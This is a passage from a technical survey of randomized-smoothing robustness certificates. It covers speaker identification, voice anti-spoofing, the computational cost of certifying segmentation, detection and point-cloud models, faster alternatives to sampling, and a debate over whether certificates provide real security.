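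Certified accuracy fell as the number of enrolled speakers rose from 118 to 7,323. Adding speakers also makes the certificate less reliable, because the algorithm estimates the distance to every centroid and all the estimates must hold at once. Each estimate has a failure probability of 0.001, and Korzh and colleagues give the overall failure probability for K speakers as 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(K+1). This is 67% for 1,118 speakers and 99.9% for 7,323. These figures assume that the estimates fail independently, although they share the same noisy copies. The true risk is probably much lower because the estimates are conservative, but the stated guarantee provides almost no assurance. The same problem arises with pixels in SegCertify, and the same remedy would work here. Dividing the 0.001 among all the estimates would widen each margin by only about 40%.

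They prefer the embedding method because it does not need class probabilities, although ordinary smoothing gave larger radii in their own comparison with a fixed set of speakers. But the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires only an answer from each noisy run, and "the nearest enrolled speaker" is such an answer even if that person was not in the training data. If the system keeps the embeddings of the noisy copies, it can recount the votes after each enrolment without running the network again. Under either method, a new speaker with a similar voice can invalidate an old certificate.

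The certificate covers one recording, so it gives no guarantee for the next recording of the same person. The embedding method also does not apply to speaker verification, which checks whether speakers are who they claim to be and is the usual task when someone unlocks an account by voice. Since the decision is yes or no, an ordinary vote could certify it.

### Pitch, echoes and synthetic voices

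Changes in volume, pitch or room acoustics have a large ℓ2 norm, as rotations of an image do. Volume is the easiest to handle because gains in decibels add up as long as nothing clips. A system that first scales every recording to the same RMS amplitude is also unaffected by them. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a smoothing certificate that covers the worst case over a range of pitch shifts, time stretches or reverberation.

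Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, offer a weaker guarantee for detectors of synthetic speech. They draw the transformation's setting at random, run the detector on thousands of transformed copies, and compute an upper bound on the chance of a wrong answer. Like the conformal method for segmentation, this leaves out an attacker who searches for the most harmful setting. They tested one detector on 300 recordings that it had classified correctly:

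| Random transformation | Range | Recordings with a bound below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Removing high frequencies | above 2.5–3 kHz | 99.0% |
| Volume | ±10 dB | 98.7% |
| Volume | −10 to +20 dB | 89.3% |
| Time stretching | 0.75 to 1.35 | 83.0% |
| Pitch | ±6 semitones | 61.3% |
| Background noise | SNR of 15 to 30 dB | 37.3% |
| Reverberation | recorded rooms | 8.7% |

The figures for noise and reverberation may be low even if the detector works, because a recording lowers them whenever the method cannot reach its target failure probability of one in a million. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that a loose bound is hard to tell apart from a weak detector.

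Their strictest results are stronger than the evidence supports. When high frequencies are removed, they report an error chance below 1 in 100,000 for 97.7% of recordings, based on 20,000 copies of each. But a detector that fails on one setting in 10,000 would still get all 20,000 copies right about 14% of the time. The method arrives at its lower figure by estimating how much the detector's scores vary, using an approximation meant for normally distributed data. This estimate can be far too low if the sample misses rare failures.

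They also bounded the share of speech from each of six text-to-speech systems that the detector would accept as genuine, with bounds ranging from 14% to 52%. After further training on samples from the same system, the bounds fell to between 6% and 27%, but five of the six missed the target failure probability. Each bound applies only to the system that produced the samples, so a new text-to-speech system needs a new test.

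## What certification costs in computation

A smoothing certificate can take from a hundred to several hundred thousand runs of the base model. The number of runs is a poor guide to the total time, because one run takes about half a second on a street scene and a ten-thousandth of a second on a small photograph, and counting the resulting predictions can take longer than running the model.

### Where the time goes

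Fischer and colleagues needed 93 seconds to certify a Cityscapes image with 100 noisy copies on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. A plain prediction took 0.52 seconds. Computing p-values took about 30 of the 93 seconds, and running the network on 110 copies (the 100 plus a first batch of 10) took nearly all the rest. Each copy took 0.57 seconds, so processing several at once saved no time. It does save time with small inputs. Segmenting one ShapeNet point cloud took 0.57 seconds, but certifying it with 1,000 copies took only 54 seconds because the card processed 50 copies at a time.

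Segmentation systems often process an image at several sizes and average the results. For Cityscapes, Fischer and colleagues tried six sizes, each with a mirror image, which makes 12 network runs per copy. This added about a quarter of an hour per image, bringing certification to 1,041 seconds, with almost no benefit. Certified accuracy stayed at 0.88, mean IoU fell from 0.59 to 0.57, and abstention fell from 11% to 9%.

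Most of the 30 seconds spent computing p-values is avoidable. With n = 100, a pixel's vote count is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the threshold τ is the same for every pixel, so only 101 different p-values are possible. A program can compute these once, then look up the right one for each of the two million pixels. Fischer and colleagues write that they did not optimize their code for speed.

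The same overhead probably distorts a newer comparison. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* reports that SegCertify takes about 600 times as long as its own one-pass network on an A100, a much faster data-centre processor. But SegCertify took 60.3 seconds with 60 copies and 63.3 seconds with 120, so about 57 seconds did not depend on the number of copies. The paper attributes the running time to running the network and computing the p-values. If the p-values take up most of those 57 seconds, a lookup table would reduce certification with 120 copies to about 6 seconds, and the one-pass network would be about 60 times as fast as SegCertify.

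Voting takes more computation when the outputs are sentences. Olivier and Raj consider ROVER impractical for more than 50 transcripts because it slows down so much as the number grows. Center smoothing looks for the output closest to the others, and comparing every pair among 10,000 outputs takes about 50 million comparisons. Seferis and colleagues' method for vision-language models uses a second language model to compare each new answer with the distinct answers found so far. This can take almost 5,000 comparisons if 1,000 answers fall into five groups.

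Memory is less of a problem because the amount needed for a vote does not grow with n. A program can add each copy's votes to a running count and then discard the copy. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that smoothing needs only enough memory to run the model, and that any number of processors can share the copies. In segmentation, though, even one copy takes a lot of memory. The scores for 19 classes at 2.1 million pixels take about 160 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format, and Fischer and colleagues could process only four full-size copies at a time.

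The base model only has to be prepared once. One pass through the training images took Fischer and colleagues four minutes on eight graphics cards, as much processor time as certifying about 20 Cityscapes images. Certifying their 100 test images took about 2.6 hours, or 29 hours when the model ran 12 times on each noisy copy. This explains why so many results for certified segmentation come from only 100 images.

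### Times for different tasks

The single-label times in this table come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, and the RTX 2080 Ti times come from Fischer and colleagues. The remaining row is the newer SegCertify measurement described above.

| Task | Hardware | Noisy copies | Plain prediction | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, CIFAR-10 | A100 | 100,000 | – | 9.8 s |
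| One label, CIFAR-10, small network | Raspberry Pi 4 | 100,000 | – | 691 s |
| One label, ImageNet | A100 | 100,000 | – | 124 s |
| Pixel labels, Pascal Context | RTX 2080 Ti | 100 | 0.18 s | 19 s |
| Pixel labels, Cityscapes | RTX 2080 Ti | 100 | 0.52 s | 93 s |
| Pixel labels, Cityscapes, 12 runs per copy | RTX 2080 Ti | 100 | 9.0 s | 1,041 s |
| Pixel labels, Cityscapes at 1024 × 1024 | A100 | 120 | – | 63 s |
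| Point labels, ShapeNet | RTX 2080 Ti | 1,000 | 0.57 s | 54 s |
| Point labels, ShapeNet | RTX 2080 Ti | 10,000 | 0.57 s | 497 s |

Only large differences in the table are meaningful, because the networks, code and hardware all vary. The older times also overstate how long the same computation would take today. On the A100, each additional copy of a street scene took about 0.05 seconds, roughly a tenth of the 2021 figure, although the images had half as many pixels and the network was different. Total times have not fallen nearly as much, because researchers now use larger networks. Certifying an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in 2019 and 124 seconds in the 2026 paper.

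Running time also depends on more than the number of copies. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, localized smoothing took 1,204 seconds for a Cityscapes image with 153,600 copies. That is about 8 milliseconds per copy, far less than in either SegCertify experiment.

Median smoothing for object detection takes 2,000 detector runs per image, or ten million for the 5,000 test images that Chiang and colleagues used. At 100 runs per second, this would take 28 hours. For point clouds, certificates that check a grid of parameters multiply the number of runs by the size of the grid. A grid of 21 tapers with 10,000 copies each takes 210,000 runs, although a network for 64 points is small and fast.

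Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to report memory, time and how well a method runs in parallel together, so that users can compare methods. They point to the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP, which runs entries on prescribed hardware but does not include smoothing.

### Prediction at the speed of a camera

A smoothed image classifier needs far fewer noisy copies of an image for prediction than for certification, but with SegCertify the difference is small. Its smoothed model returns a label for a pixel only if the label's share of the votes exceeds τ. Certification requires the same test for every pixel, so Fischer and colleagues use one procedure for both. They suggest a larger failure probability α and fewer copies when only a prediction is needed, but with τ = 0.75, raising α from 0.001 to 0.1 only lowers the minimum number of copies for a Cityscapes image from 75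 to 59.

SegCertify needed 93 seconds for one image. In that time, a camera running at 30 images per second records about 2,800, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.3 kilometres. To keep up with the camera, SegCertify would have to process an image every 33 milliseconds. Faster hardware is still too slow: at 0.05 seconds per copy, an A100 takes almost 4 seconds to process 75 copies, so keeping up would require more than 100 A100s working in parallel, even without the time for p-values.

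### Drawing fewer copies

Many certificates for single labels use more copies than necessary. If 90% of the copies agree and α = 0.001, the certified radius is about 1.26σ with 100,000 copies and still about 1.11σ with 1,000. The loss of radius is larger when the votes are nearly unanimous, since the same reduction in copies lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. Seferis and colleagues derived formulas for this loss and concluded that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of copies is often enough. For a vision-language model that takes one second per answer, 100,000 copies would take 28 hours and 1,000 copies 17 minutes.

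This reduction in computation does not apply to segmentation, because SegCertify already uses only 100 copies at τ = 0.75 and cannot certify anything with fewer than 75.

A sequential test stops sampling as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary test fixes the number of samples, n, in advance, because repeatedly checking the votes and stopping when they look favourable would make a false certificate more likely. In 2024, Voráček proposed confidence bounds that remain valid however often one checks them. In the experiments of *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, his method cut certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 124 to 25 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy hardly changed. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, it was 45.6% with the sequential test and 45.4% without it.

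Sequential tests suit segmentation in principle, because whether a label's share exceeds τ is a yes-or-no question. However, they still need at least 75 copies at τ = 0.75, so they can save at most 25 of the usual 100. At τ = 0.95 they need at least 419 of the usual 500. All the pixels share the same copies, so the program has to keep sampling for the pixel that needs the most copies or abstain on it.

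Object detection can sometimes be certified with fewer noisy copies. With the settings of Chiang and colleagues, the largest of 148 sampled values of a coordinate is a valid upper bound on its 92.5th percentile. This bound is looser than one from 2,000 copies, but it may be enough to show that the overlap stays above 0.5 for a large object whose box hardly moves under noise. Boxes that appear in only some of the runs would still need many more copies.

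*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare et al., 2023) reuses a network's old certificates to certify a modified version of the network, such as a compressed one. If the old and new networks disagree on at most 2% of the noisy copies of an image, the leading class's share can fall by at most two percentage points. Certifying the new network therefore only requires bounding the disagreement, which takes few noisy copies if the networks almost always agree.

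Tightening that bound for two million pixels takes many copies. Even if the networks agree on a pixel in all 100 copies, the true disagreement could be as high as 19% at the strictest test level for a Cityscapes image, so the old certificate would have to show a share of 94% to guarantee 75% for the new network. The same 100 copies would be enough to run SegCertify on the new network from scratch. Reuse also requires an old certificate for the same image, so it helps with a fixed test set but not with new pictures from a camera.

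### Replacing the copies with a formula

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which the 2026 paper proposes, runs the network once and calculates how noise would affect the result. It treats the network as linear around the image, so Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian variation in the class scores. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities that add up to 1. The method draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which takes far less time than running the network 100,000 times. It counts how often each class has the highest probability and applies the usual formula for the radius.

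Certification took 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, which was 11 to 14 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certification time for a small network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

The linear approximation is the weak point because it holds only for small changes, and the noise can be large. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, while the maximum norm of a picture that size is about 55. The paper bounds the error of the Dirichlet approximation, assuming that the class scores vary little, but not the error of treating the network as linear. The confidence interval covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, so drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce any error from the approximations.

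For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified the correct label for 8.4% of the pictures, about what guessing would achieve, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified 85.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 67.0%. The Laplace-Bridged Smoothing paper presents this as an advantage, since its method does not require training on noise. But a positive radius requires that the class wins more than half of the noisy runs, and 100,000 actual runs per picture produced such a majority for very few pictures. If both methods used the same network, these results suggest that most of the new certificates are incorrect for the smoothed version of that network.

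The certificate does not apply to the linear approximation, because the approximation is different for every image and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires the same base model before and after the attack. Until someone bounds the approximation's error, the reported radii are estimates without a guarantee.

The method would also lose its speed on segmentation. It has to calculate how strongly each class score responds to the input values, and a Cityscapes image has 40 million scores and 6.3 million input values. Doing this directly would take millions of passes through the network, compared with about 100 for SegCertify.

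The same paper describes another shortcut, Accelerated Smoothing, which trains a second network to predict the vote counts. The method takes 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but preparing the training data took 180 to 190 hours, and the method offers no formal guarantee.

### Networks that need one run

Of these remedies, only Lipschitz-constrained networks are fast enough for live camera images and have a proof for structured outputs. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, such a network segmented and certified a 1024 × 1024 street scene in about 0.1 seconds. For smaller medical images, one run took about 0.05 seconds.

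The guarantee is much weaker in the medical experiment, where the network marks polyps, small growths in the bowel, in endoscope images. Under the certificate, an attack could make the network miss at most 61% of polyp pixels at a radius of 0.1 and at most 87% at a radius of 0.3. At the larger radius, the certificate therefore guarantees detection of only about an eighth of the polyp's area.

The design also excludes standard transformers, because their attention layers have no fixed limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes. According to the paper, its networks need less computation than smoothing but are less accurate, and it suggests combining the two approaches. Object detection doesn't yet offer this choice, because nobody has derived comparable certificates for complete lists of boxes.

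### Whether the cost buys security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers now present them, may offer more of an appearance of security than actual security. Their main objection is that a certificate doesn't show whether an input is clean. If an attacker has already altered an image of a dog so that it is classified as a wolf, the smoothed model may certify "wolf" with a large radius. Their extreme example is a useless classifier that certifies every input because it always gives the same class 75% of the votes.

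They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a published radius can skip searching within that distance of the image, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker can also choose a change that the certificate does not cover, such as a rotation. An operator who hears "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

They consider the reply that some protection is better than none, and answer that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and they support it with a comparison to privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising. They give no evidence from people who operate certified models.

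A certificate computed on an attacked image also covers the clean original if the original lies within the radius R, so an attack that changed the answer must have been larger than R. The operator needs to know how large an attack could be, but not whether one took place.

This answers the objection about attacked inputs, but few operators know such a limit, and the certified radii are small. An attacker can alter a street scene by far more than the radius SegCertify certifies without anyone noticing.

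Cullen and colleagues' argument is strongest against certifying every input in a running system, which also takes the most computation. Before deployment, developers can certify a test set whose correct labels they know. A certified "wolf" on a picture of a dog then counts as an error, so the useless classifier scores low. At 93 seconds per image, certifying 500 street scenes takes about 13 hours on one 2018 graphics card. Developers can repeat that for each new version of a model, but the result is an average over the test images and gives no guarantee for the next image from the camera.
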